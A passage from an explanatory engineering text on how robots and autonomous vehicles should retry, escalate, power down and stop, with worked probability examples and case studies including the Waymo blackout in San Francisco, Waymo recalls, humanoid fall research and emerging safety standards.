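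Whether the fourth premise is true depends on where the robot is. It was true for the Cruise taxi, which could have waited in its lane for an ambulance, but not for the Waymo taxi on the trolley tracks in San Diego.

### The chance that another attempt will work

A retry often succeeds when the cause of an anomaly is transient, such as glare on a camera, but rarely when it is persistent, such as the Spirit rover's full memory. The robot may not be able to detect which kind of cause is present, but each failed retry is further evidence that the cause is persistent.

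Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of anomalies are transient and a retry clears 90% of those. The other 20% are persistent, and a retry clears only 5% of them. The chance that the first attempt works is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73

If it fails, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the cause is transient. This is the share of all failed first attempts that had a transient cause:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.08 / 0.27 ≈ 0.30

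The chance that the second attempt works is then 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.05, which is also about 0.30. The same calculation gives the later rows of the table.

| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the cause is transient | Chance that the next attempt works | Anomalies the next attempt clears, out of an original 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 73% | 730 |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 82 |
| 2 | 4% | 9% | 16 |
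| 3 | 0.5% | 5% | 9 |

The chances fall so fast because a persistent cause is 9.5 times as likely as a transient one to make an attempt fail (95% versus 10%), so each failure divides the odds of a transient cause by 9.5. Those odds start at 4 to 1 in favour and are more than 20 to 1 against after two failures.

To set the retry budget, designers can compare the benefit of success with the cost of trying. If *p* is the chance that the next attempt works, *V* the value of success and *c* the cost of the attempt, including any harm it might do, the attempt is worthwhile when

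*pV* > *c*

Suppose that a successful retry avoids a call-out costing 100 units and that each attempt costs 15. The first attempt saves 73 units on average and the second 30, but the third saves only 9, less than it costs, so the budget should be two attempts. If 99% of anomalies were transient instead of 80%, the first four attempts would have success chances of 89%, 83%, 49% and 14%, and the budget would rise only to three. Designers therefore don't need a precise estimate of how many anomalies are transient.

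The possible harm matters more. If an attempt has one chance in 1,000 of causing an injury, and the designers count the injury as 100,000 units, the expected harm alone is 100 units. Even the first attempt is then not worth making, although it would probably work.

The calculation assumes that every attempt is the same, but in the door-handle experiment, restarting from a new position sometimes worked after a pause and a nudge had failed. A different strategy therefore needs its own estimate of its chance of success. The retry limit should not fully reset, though, because the earlier failures still make a persistent cause more likely. Operators can check the estimates against their logs by counting how often first, second and third attempts succeed.

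### Rules for a recovery procedure

#### Budgets and counters

A retry budget should limit the number of attempts, the total time and anything that recovery uses up, such as fuel or battery charge. NEAR's rules limited how many times the spacecraft could switch computers, but not how much fuel it could use in total. Once it had used all its allowed switches, it also lost its protection against long momentum dumps. A machine that uses up its retry budget should instead move to a more restrictive state.

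Limits can also interfere with each other. NEAR's steering software used its own timer to end a dump after 270 seconds. Starting and finishing the dump took extra time, so even a dump that ended properly could exceed the outer rule's 300-second limit and cause an unnecessary switch. Hoffman and colleagues recommended setting the timers further apart.

A robot has to keep its count of failed attempts through a restart. Otherwise it would treat every attempt as the first, with a 73% chance of success, when the real chance had fallen to 5%. The Spirit rover counted its restarts and used the count to set the waiting time and to alternate between copies of the flight software, but it kept trying to use the same files. Engineers later changed the software so that repeated restarts would automatically put the rover into crippled mode.

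The counter also needs a strict reset rule. If a successful restart were enough to clear it, a robot that failed again one minute later could keep failing and restarting indefinitely. It is safer to clear the counter only after a substantial period of normal work, or when a person has dealt with the cause.

#### An independent monitor

A monitor should keep running during recovery and use information that the recovery routine does not rely on. Wheel slip provided such information for the Cruise taxi. JAXA now recommends that satellites without usable star-tracker data check their orientation with a Sun sensor or the power from their solar panels. Either might have revealed Hitomi's rotation hours before it fired its thrusters.

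Independence can be hard to achieve on a single computer. A watchdog timer restarts a computer unless the software keeps resetting the timer to show that it is still working. In 2013, several programs on NASA's Curiosity rover hung, but the software went on resetting the timers, according to *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, a NASA account. The computer could not turn off to let the batteries recharge, and the rover might have lost power within three to six days. Engineers bypassed the flight software and switched to the backup computer. They later added a timer that limits how long the computer can stay on.

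*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) also separates the monitor from the AI model that plans the robot's actions, putting permission checks, monitoring and recovery in a layer outside the model. In simulations where conditions changed while the robot was working, this layer reduced the rate of unsafe continuation from 100% to 22%, and 91% of recoveries succeeded. Filters that only checked actions beforehand could not detect problems that arose later. These trials did not include a physical robot.

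Engineers sometimes have to suspend a monitor during recovery, for example to let an arm move back into its permitted area. The other monitors should stay on, with stricter limits on speed and force if possible.

#### One-way escalation and latches

After a failed recovery, a robot should move only towards more restrictive states until a person intervenes. For the warehouse robot, the states could be working slowly, standing still with the motors powered, and switched off. If it is allowed two recovery attempts in each of the first two states, it will make at most four before it switches off. This prevents an endless loop, provided that the attempt counter works and every attempt has a time limit.

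Designers should rank the states by what the machine may do in them. When the Cruise taxi pulled over, it was heading for a state its designers considered safer, but to get there it had to go from standing still to driving. Under a one-way rule, it would have needed outside permission to move.

NEAR's designers had adopted a similar rule, that the spacecraft could not move to a higher operating mode without intervention from the ground. But their software did not fully follow it. After a restart, the simpler steering computer could hand control back to the main flight computer, even if it had taken over because of a problem. Hoffman and colleagues thought it too risky to change this on NEAR and recommended correcting it on later missions.

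The one-way rule doesn't apply when a recovery succeeds, so a robot that has halted for a person can resume by itself once it verifies that the person is gone.

Once the budget is used up, a latch should hold the robot in its restrictive state until a person releases it. The latch has to survive a loss of power. Spirit's first crippled-mode setting did not, so engineers had to resend the command every Martian day. They later added a permanent setting.

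A latch must also leave people a way to reach the machine. The engineers who rescued Spirit and Curiosity could send commands that did not depend on the flight software. The machine must also be able to wait while people investigate. When Spirit restarted unexpectedly in April 2009, it entered a stable mode. SpaceNews reported that the rover's project manager said it was "taking care of itself" and expected that it could stay in that mode for some time while engineers looked for the cause.

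### When one more attempt is justified

Strict escalation leaves some machines stuck that one more attempt would have freed. In the example, a limit of two attempts leaves 189 of every 1,000 anomalies for people to handle. A third attempt would have cleared 16 of them, or about one in 12. Across a large fleet, that could mean many unnecessary call-outs and blocked roads.

Concern about the disruption a stopped robot causes can affect how designers plan its recovery. Hitomi's team left the Sun sensor out of the check partly because it might have interrupted observations with needless safe holds. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly.

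The objection is sound when another attempt uses few resources and can do no harm even if the robot's information is wrong. If an attempt in the example used less than 5 units, trying again would always be worthwhile, because an attempt succeeds 5% of the time even when the cause is persistent. A stationary robot can reasonably keep scanning an aisle or trying to reconnect to a network, as long as it has enough power to wait.

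Retrying makes sense when the cause is likely to clear with time. If a pallet is blocking the aisle, three failed checks in one minute are little evidence of whether it will still be there in an hour. The robot should wait longer between attempts instead of giving up.

A machine may also have to try again because its resting place is dangerous or because nobody can help. A car stopped on a railway crossing can't wait for a technician. Curiosity's failure came 35 days before the Sun's position was due to stop engineers from sending commands for 25 Martian days. During that time, a latch that required their permission to try again would have been safe only if the rover could wait that long.

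The objection is much weaker when the attempt could hurt someone or would repeat the same mistake. NEAR's engine was healthy, but an immediate second burn would probably have produced the same jolt and exceeded the same limit. The burn two weeks later succeeded after engineers had found out why the first one stopped.

People can also authorise an extra recovery attempt that the machine isn't allowed to make by itself. This takes time, but sometimes not much. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the collision, at most about three seconds after it first stopped. They could see and hear that it had hit a pedestrian, but by then it was already pulling over.

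## Powering down

If recovery fails, the warehouse robot's last step is to cut power to its motors. Until then, a software error or a late command could set the stopped robot's wheels turning again. Without power, the motors cannot respond to either.

When the motors are disconnected, the rest of the robot can stay on. Its radio can transmit its location and the reason it stopped, and its scanner can keep monitoring the aisle, provided that neither can reconnect the motors.

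### What remains when the motors lose power

Cutting power to the motors leaves several other sources of energy in place. The table gives invented examples.

| Source | Example | Energy | What it can do | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | A 20 kg bin held one metre up | 200 joules | Pull the arm down | Lower the bin first, or brake the joints |
| Momentum | The 200 kg robot at 1.5 metres per second | 225 joules | Carry the robot into someone | Slow down before cutting power |
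| A spring | Stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, compressed by 10 cm | 50 joules | Throw a joint back when a catch opens | Release the spring slowly, or pin the joint |
| Compressed air | One litre at 6 bar above normal pressure | Up to about 760 joules | Push a piston out | Vent the air, unless it is holding up a load |
| Battery | 1 kilowatt-hour | 3.6 million joules | Cause a shock or a fire | Disconnect it before repairs |

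Whether a robot keeps hold of a load after powering down depends on its gripper. A vacuum gripper loses its hold as air leaks in, so it drops the load some time after the power goes off. A spring-closed gripper keeps hold of the load, but it also keeps hold of a hand caught in it, so people nearby need a way to open it without power.

### Spring-applied brakes

Robot arms usually hold themselves up with spring-applied brakes. Springs press a plate against a friction disc on the motor shaft. To free the joint, the controller sends current through an electromagnet, which pulls the plate back. If the current stops for any reason, such as a pressed button, a cut cable or a flat battery, the springs close the brake.

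In the earlier example, a 20 kg part at full stretch loaded the shoulder joint with about 200 newton-metres. With a 100-to-1 gearbox between motor and joint, a brake on the motor shaft has to resist only about 2 newton-metres, so it can be small and light. But if the gearbox breaks and disconnects the shaft from the arm, the brake can no longer hold the arm. A brake on the joint itself avoids this problem but has to be about 100 times as strong.

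Brakes also wear out, and oil can make them slip. A robot can test a brake by closing it, pushing against it with the motor and checking that the joint stays still. The test is useful only if the motor pushes at least as hard as the heaviest load would.

### Cutting power without the main computer

The main computer may be the part that has failed, as on the Spirit rover, so the circuit that cuts the power has to work without it.

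In a common arrangement, the emergency stop button and the safety sensors connect to a separate safety controller. This controller holds closed two switches wired in series in the motors' power supply. Opening either switch cuts the power, so the stop still works if one sticks closed. The main computer can send a shutdown request, but no command from it can keep the switches closed.

A category 1 stop is harder to arrange, because the main computer often controls how the robot slows down. The safety controller therefore starts a timer and cuts the power when the time runs out, whether or not the robot has finished. Half a second might be enough for an arm. If a humanoid needs 1.5 seconds to settle on its feet and another two to kneel, a two-second timer would cut the power while it was still on its way down. Four seconds would be long enough, but would leave a possibly faulty computer controlling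 live motors for twice as long.

### How much energy a fall releases

A humanoid of mass *m* whose centre of mass drops by a height *h* releases the energy

*E* = *mgh*

For example, a 65 kg robot that drops 0.8 metres releases 65 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 510 joules. This is more than twice the warehouse robot's kinetic energy at full speed, and about the same as the energy released by dropping its 20 kg bin from 2.6 metres. If the robot kneels first, leaving a drop of only 0.4 metres, the energy halves to 255 joules.

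Kneeling first reduces the impact speed by less, from 4.0 metres per second to 2.8 for the centre of mass in a free drop. With limp legs, the full drop could take as little as 0.4 seconds, which gives someone standing beside the robot almost no time to step away. A robot that topples stiffly takes longer to fall, but its head lands faster. If it behaved like a uniform rod of length *L* = 1.7 metres pivoting at the feet, its head would hit the floor at √(3*gL*), or about 7 metres per second.

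Brakes in every joint would not solve this, because a humanoid whose joints lock in mid-stride falls over. One that locks while standing still would also be easy to topple. With its centre of mass 0.9 metres up and feet that reach 15 centimetres in front of the ankles, a forward push of about 106 newtons at that height would tip it over, and someone leaning on it could push harder than that.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded accidents between people and humanoids into twelve types. The most common is a robot falling onto a person, with 18 cases, ahead of blows from an arm or torso, with 15. These counts don't show how often humanoids fall on people per hour of work, but they suggest that stopping a humanoid in a way that makes it fall is a poor default near people.

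### Agility's successive designs

Treating a lost signal like a pressed stop button is a sound rule for an arm with brakes, but it can make a biped fall when the radio fails. Agility Robotics encountered this problem with its humanoid Digit. By the company's own account, the third-generation robot's only safety function was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, which created a new danger because communication problems could make Digit fall.

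Agility next put a safety controller on the robot itself to intervene if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. The company also added a category 1 stop, which takes effect when someone presses the emergency stop or the robot loses communication. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that after an emergency stop is pressed, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. The safety controller's functions meet performance level d, according to the company's announcement on Business Wire. That rating applies to the safety controller, but the robot also needs working balance control to stay upright during the stop.

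Agility judged that these changes did not protect people near the robot well enough, and it has kept every deployed Digit behind physical barriers.

### Knowing whether a stop will succeed

A controlled stop may fail if it begins at a bad moment, such as when the robot is leaning over a table with one foot in the air. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the chance that a stop beginning in state *x* will work:

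*V*(*x*) = the probability that the robot reaches its final pose within a set time, without a fall or a forbidden collision on the way

Nobody can calculate the exact chance that the stop will succeed for a robot with many joints, so researchers estimate it in simulation. They put a simulated robot into states recorded during a task, trigger the stop and record whether it succeeds. A neural network learns to predict the result. Most states during ordinary work are easy to stop from, so the method runs further simulations mainly on the states where the network's predictions are worst. On a real robot, the monitor triggers the stop automatically whenever the predicted chance of success falls below a threshold *α*.

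By then the chance of stopping safely is already below *α*. If *α* is 99%, a stop that begins right at the threshold will fail about once in 100 times, even if the network is accurate. A sudden slip could take the robot well past the threshold before the monitor reacts. The monitor also covers only the task and surroundings that the engineers simulated.

In this work, the robot finishes standing on both feet, so it still has to sit or kneel before it can power down.

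### Falling under control

Some falls are unavoidable, and researchers have recently tried to make them less violent. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks trained for the Unitree G1, a small humanoid. One predicts when a fall is unavoidable. The other then takes over the motors and positions the body so that sturdy parts, such as the torso and thighs, land before the head and hands. The table gives results from more than 5,000 simulated falls.

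| Response to the fall | Average peak contact force | Peak impulse | Contact with the head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 426 N·s | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 260 N·s | 82% |
| Damping: joints resist movement but hold no position | 3,138 N | 220 N·s | 56% |
| Trained fall | 1,279 N | 181 N·s | 0.7% |

The paper's headline figure, a 68% cut in contact force from the trained fall, is relative to a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with damping, a more realistic alternative, the cut is 59%. On the real robot, the researchers measured impulse, which is force added up over time, and the trained fall reduced its peak from 367 to 286 newton-seconds, a 22% cut. This smaller reduction is consistent with the simulation, where impulse fell by only 18% relative to damping. The two impulse figures cover different lengths of time, so they are only roughly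 comparable, and the paper doesn't report how many real falls the comparison is based on.

The predictor gave an average warning of 0.41 seconds before impact, too little time for the robot to kneel in a controlled way. It misclassified 0.06% of stable states as falls. At 50 predictions a second, that would be 108 false alarms an hour if the errors were evenly spread, and each could make a healthy robot drop to the floor. Ordinary walking would probably cause fewer, because the test runs included deliberate disturbances. The real robot also raised no false alarms when the researchers pushed it gently. The method works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground.

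A robot can't control its fall if its power is cut immediately, because its motors stop working. In simulations reported in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a robot whose motors went limp had higher accelerations and joint forces than robots that kept control as they fell. In a demonstration on a real G1 humanoid, the motors produced no torque for half a second, as in a brief power failure, and the robot then regained its balance. One demonstration doesn't show how reliably a robot can recover from a momentary loss of power.

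Padding needs no power to soften a fall. It lengthens the distance over which the body comes to rest, and the average force is the energy divided by that distance. Absorbing 510 joules within 5 centimetres takes about 10,000 newtons on average, and within 10 centimetres half as much. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports real falls of a humanoid called PM01, including falls after a loss of power. Without protection, the robot broke after one or two hard falls, with cracked housings, damaged circuit boards and jammed motors. With pads, it withstood more than thirty without visible damage, and the median impact pressure dropped from 19.5 to 11.3 megapascals.

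These experiments measured damage to robots. A robot that throws out an arm to protect its head could hit someone, and padding that protects its circuit boards may not prevent a head injury to a child it falls on. There is better support for protecting people by having the robot kneel early, which reduces the energy of a fall, and by keeping people out of falling distance.

### Rules for robots that need power to stay upright

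In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. According to BSI, existing standards don't fully cover humanoids in factories because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the main industrial robot standard leaves out the risks of mobility, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply in industry.

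ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". These robots, which may have two legs, four legs or wheels, must keep correcting their balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The standard excludes robots in homes and other non-industrial places. ISO lists it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means consultation has begun. The public summary does not describe how the robots must stop.

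The final version of ISO 25785-1 is probably well over a year away. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project, prEN ISO 25785-1, which began in January 2026.

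The EU's Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for about a year and a half before this standard is due. From 20 January 2027, it sets these general requirements for stops and restarts:

- After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to the moving parts concerned. If the work requires power to stay on, the machine must monitor the standstill and maintain it.
- An emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating further risks. Releasing the button must not restart the machine.
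- Neither a loss of power nor its return may create a dangerous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding.
- Restarting after a stop takes a deliberate action on a control. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if this creates no danger.
- A remote supervisor may stop or start an autonomous mobile machine, or send it to a safe position, only while able to see the area, directly or indirectly, and while its protective devices work.

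The rule on power failure is especially demanding for a humanoid, because it can fall when it loses power and no battery or cable is perfectly reliable. A maker could meet the rule by fencing off the robot so that it can't fall on anyone, or perhaps by adding a backup supply that lasts long enough for the robot to kneel. Without a dedicated standard, each maker has to argue that its own design meets the rule.

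China is considering binding rules as well. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua, describes a public consultation from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans for mandatory national standards for humanoids, including their mechanical and electrical safety. The standards are still only planned, so they do not yet set any requirements on stopping.

### Machines that cannot be switched off where they are

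A robot lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair can't safely let go halfway. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, use this example to separate two decisions that are easy to confuse, withdrawing a robot's permission to continue and stopping its movement. They propose that a robot that loses its permission should

1. switch to a limited fallback mode;
2. slow down and do only what it needs to finish safely;
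3. reach a safe intermediate state, for example with the patient back in a supported position;
4. ask a qualified person to take over;
5. make a controlled stop if nobody does so in time.

For breaches of hard limits, such as excessive force, they allow an immediate power cut whatever the robot is doing. But a lifting robot may exceed its force limit while the patient is in the air, and cutting the power could then drop the patient. Spring-applied brakes in the lift would reduce this risk by holding the patient up after the power goes. Staff would then need a hand crank or something similar to lower the patient.

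Eide and Holt present a design without experiments and don't specify how long each step may take. This matters because if a nurse needs three minutes to arrive and the patient can safely hang in the sling for only one, the robot has to be able to set the patient down by itself.

Other machines also need to move before they switch off, or to keep something running. A drone has to land first, and a spacecraft may never be able to switch off completely. The warehouse robot can power down almost anywhere, but it should first move away from any fire door it would otherwise hold open.

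### Approved exit states

A person may also need to interrupt a robot that is working perfectly, for example because a customer has cancelled an order. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, an article in a trade magazine published on 2 November, treats this withdrawal of permission as different from a fault or a hazard. An action can be safe but no longer authorised, and stopping it halfway can create a risk. Gill-Lakhowal proposes that automation teams approve the states in which a robot may end a task early. For the warehouse robot, an invented plan might look like this:

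| Phase when permission ends | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Driving without a load | Stop at the side of the aisle and cut motor power |
| Gripping a bin that still rests on the shelf | Let go, withdraw the arm and cut motor power |
| Bin halfway off the shelf | Push it back, check that it is stable, then let go |
| Carrying the bin | Stop, lower the bin to the floor and cut motor power |
| Passing through a fire door | Clear the doorway, then follow the exit for carrying |

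Some of this may already exist. Gill-Lakhowal points to standard machine states in packaging and batch processing and to the positions devices take when they fail, but recommends checking that these cover every case.

Gill-Lakhowal also suggests withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the plan. Such a test can miss short phases. If a task takes 100 seconds and the bin is halfway off the shelf for two of them, testers would need 149 random withdrawals for a 95% chance of hitting that phase at least once. They can save time by choosing random moments within each phase instead of across the whole task.

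The robot must also check throughout the task that it still has permission to act. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) simulated an excavator whose dumping site closed 2.8 seconds after it received the command to dump. A system that checked permission only when issuing the command let the excavator drop 1.23 cubic metres into the closed site. A system that kept checking detected the closure at the next control step and stopped the excavator. But the simulation froze the machine while the software computed how to stop. A real boom with a full bucket would have kept moving during that time, which is a good reason to prepare safe ways to stop in advance.

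Old commands can also cause trouble. *NavGPT-3* (2026) describes a robot navigation design in which every permission has a version number, and every command carries the number that was current when the software issued it. Withdrawing the permission changes the number, so the robot rejects commands already in the queue. If no valid command remains, it stops. A robot that can't safely stop where it is would need a separate permission for its approved exit, because the same check would otherwise block its move to safety.

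### Restoring power

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* lists 126 accidents, six of which happened when a humanoid stopped or restarted. Restoring power is risky partly because people often approach a stopped robot to find out what is wrong with it.

The person who restores power should be trained for the job and know why the robot shut down. Anyone who has to work within reach of the robot can first lock its power switch in the off position with their own padlock. US workplace rules on this practice, called lockout, generally allow only the person who fitted a lock to remove it, so a colleague elsewhere can't turn the robot on by mistake. The rules also require workers to release or restrain stored energy and check that the machine is isolated before they start. For mobile robots, a new US industry standard, ANSI/A3 R15.08-3-2026, covers what the companies that use them must do in daily operation,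 according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

For the warehouse robot, a sensible procedure would be:

1. Find out why the robot powered down, and remove the object from under its chassis.
2. Walk the aisle to make sure that nobody is within reach, including behind the racks.
3. Check the brakes, the wheels and the bin for damage.
4. Test the scanner and the emergency stop while the motors are still off.
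5. Delete the old commands and let the robot scan its surroundings again.
6. Restore motor power with the brakes closed, then give a separate command to move, slowly at first.

These checks may not be enough if the robot lost its permission because its behaviour had become unreliable. Eide and Holt recommend that the robot first propose actions for a person to confirm, then work under full supervision, and regain its permission only after an audit has established the cause and confirmed the repair. They argue that operators need a clear way to restore a robot's permission, because those who expect any suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems.

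A fallen humanoid needs more space than the warehouse robot. The trained G1 can get up by itself within a few seconds and could hit a technician bending over it. It could also fall again in any direction as it gets up. Before anyone restores its power, everyone should be farther away than the robot is tall, and the person giving the command should be able to see all the way around it.

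## Safety against task completion

While a warehouse robot is powered down, its bin stays on the aisle floor and the delivery is delayed. A robot that stopped at the slightest sign of danger would hurt very few people, but it would also finish very little work. Designers therefore have to decide how much danger justifies a stop.

### The stopping rule

Let *p* be the chance that carrying on will harm someone, and *H* the size of that harm. Let *L* be the cost of the work lost by stopping, and *S* the expected harm from the stop itself, for example if a driver runs into a stationary car. Carrying on has an expected cost of *pH*, and stopping costs *L* + *S*. The robot should stop when

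*pH* > *L* + *S*, or equivalently *p* > (*L* + *S*)/*H*

Suppose the designers count a serious injury as a loss of 1,000,000 units and a missed delivery as a loss of 20. If stopping is harmless, the robot should stop whenever the chance of injury is above 20 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 50,000. If stopping carries an expected harm of 500 units, as it might in a motorway lane, the robot should stop only when the chance of injury is above 520 in 1,000,000, or about 1 in 1,900.

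The rule also helps with unreliable alarms. In the earlier warehouse example, only about one alarm in three was true. If one true alarm in 1,000 would lead to an injury unless the robot stopped, each alarm carries about a 1 in 3,000 chance of harm. Even though most alarms are false, that risk is high enough to justify stopping in the aisle, but not in the motorway lane.

Many robots can also slow down. Suppose slowing costs 5 units of delay and removes 80% of the danger, and stopping is harmless. Comparing the three expected costs gives these ranges:

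| Chance of injury at full speed | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 160,000 | Carry on |
| Between 1 in 160,000 and about 1 in 13,000 | Slow down |
| Above about 1 in 13,000 | Stop |

A robot that can slow down should react to weaker signs of danger than one that can only stop, but it needs to make fewer complete stops.

#### Poorly known probabilities

But nobody knows *p* this precisely. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of harm is below 1 in 50,000 would take about 150,000 comparable situations without an injury, and when a robot faces something new, there are no comparable situations to count.

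This uncertainty changes whether the robot should stop. Suppose the designers think the chance of harm is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The middle estimate is below the threshold of 1 in 50,000, so the robot would carry on if it used that figure alone. But expected loss depends on the average of the three, which is about 1 in 27,000 because the highest estimate contributes most of it, so the robot should stop.

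The same reasoning applies to *S*. If the designers are unsure whether a stop would be dangerous, the worst case raises the expected harm of stopping. "When in doubt, stop" is therefore good advice in a closed aisle, where engineers understand the stop much better than the danger, but not on a railway crossing.

Often the decision doesn't depend on a precise figure. If every plausible estimate is above 1 in 10,000, the robot in the aisle should stop whichever is right. Designers can settle such cases in advance with fixed rules, such as a protective stop whenever someone comes too near, and use estimates only where they could change the decision.

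#### Who bears the risk

The rule adds up injuries and lost deliveries as if the same person bore both. In the warehouse, the electrician could get hurt, while the operating company earns the money. If the company pays for only a tenth of the harm it causes and considers only its own costs, it will stop the robot only when the risk of injury exceeds 1 in 5,000, instead of 1 in 50,000. The electrician then faces up to ten times the risk that the rule allows.

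A company can also ignore the harm its stops do to others. In the motorway example, its threshold for stopping would then be 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 1,900, so it would stop too readily. One company can therefore be too bold in some places and too cautious in others. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that emergency crews in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles.

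Making the company pay for all of this harm would correct its incentives, but exposing the electrician to the risk could still be unfair. To justify that exposure, designers need a limit on the risk to any one person, like the limit *R*\* for rest states. The robot would discard any option above the limit and apply the stopping rule to the remaining options.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account. Its driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and some cars added to the congestion while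 they waited. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

According to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, Waymo's data listed 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes in the area affected by the blackout, and just over 800 of its cars entered that area between noon and 11 p.m. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, so about 96% of the stoppages ended in some other way. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

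City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

#### How the backlog grew

A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose cars send 30 requests a minute and the remote staff can answer 20. The queue grows by 10 a minute, so after half an hour 300 requests are waiting, and a car joining the queue at that point waits 15 minutes. Even if new requests fall to 10 a minute, the queue takes another half hour to clear.

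These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits what Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors at a hearing in March 2026, which was that the cars coped early in the blackout and the delays came as it lasted into the evening. A queue like this can also make itself longer, because a waiting car may block others that then need help. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures from that day, and suggests that treating each car as independent may make it hard to free them in the right order.

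The backlog also makes asking for a check more harmful, because the car waits longer for an answer. Suppose each minute that a car stands in a junction does an expected 30 units of harm to other people, the lost work adds a fixed 20 units, and an injury counts as 1,000,000 units. When an answer takes one minute, the total is 50 units, so asking is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing an injury. When an answer takes 15 minutes, the total is 470 units, and the chance has to be above about 1 in 2,100. A car that always asks at the same level of uncertainty may therefore ask when it shouldn't once the backlog has grown.

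#### Critics and the remedy

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure. Both would require companies to get further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. The queue is evidence for such a requirement, because the number of requests in a blackout grows with the fleet, and a staffing level that was adequate for a small fleet can fail suddenly.

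Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. In response to the blackout, it gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Jain later said the cars would not need to contact remote staff at dark signals during a regional outage.

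In the invented example, dropping a third of the requests would have been enough to stop the queue from growing. Waymo's change may go much further, and its effect on safety depends on what the checks used to catch. If remote staff almost never overruled a car at a dark signal, dropping the checks makes little difference to safety. Waymo's account does not include how often staff overruled the cars. At the March hearing, the company also declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or its ratio of remote operators to cars.

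An update for power cuts also fails to cover other emergencies. After the gridlock on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Cars that should have stopped

Waymo's cars have also made the opposite mistake. In autumn 2025, some of them stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The software has features that keep a car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After an update changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes treated the waiting car as an obstruction that should move.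 In terms of the stopping rule, the software gave too much weight to a supposed harm from waiting.

Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Its fix prioritized staying still for the bus over getting out of the way. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations came after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

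#### The closed freeway lanes

A similar conflict between two dangers arose on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction on 18 May 2026. The software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In April, other Waymo cars had driven past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software to give construction zones more weight, and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

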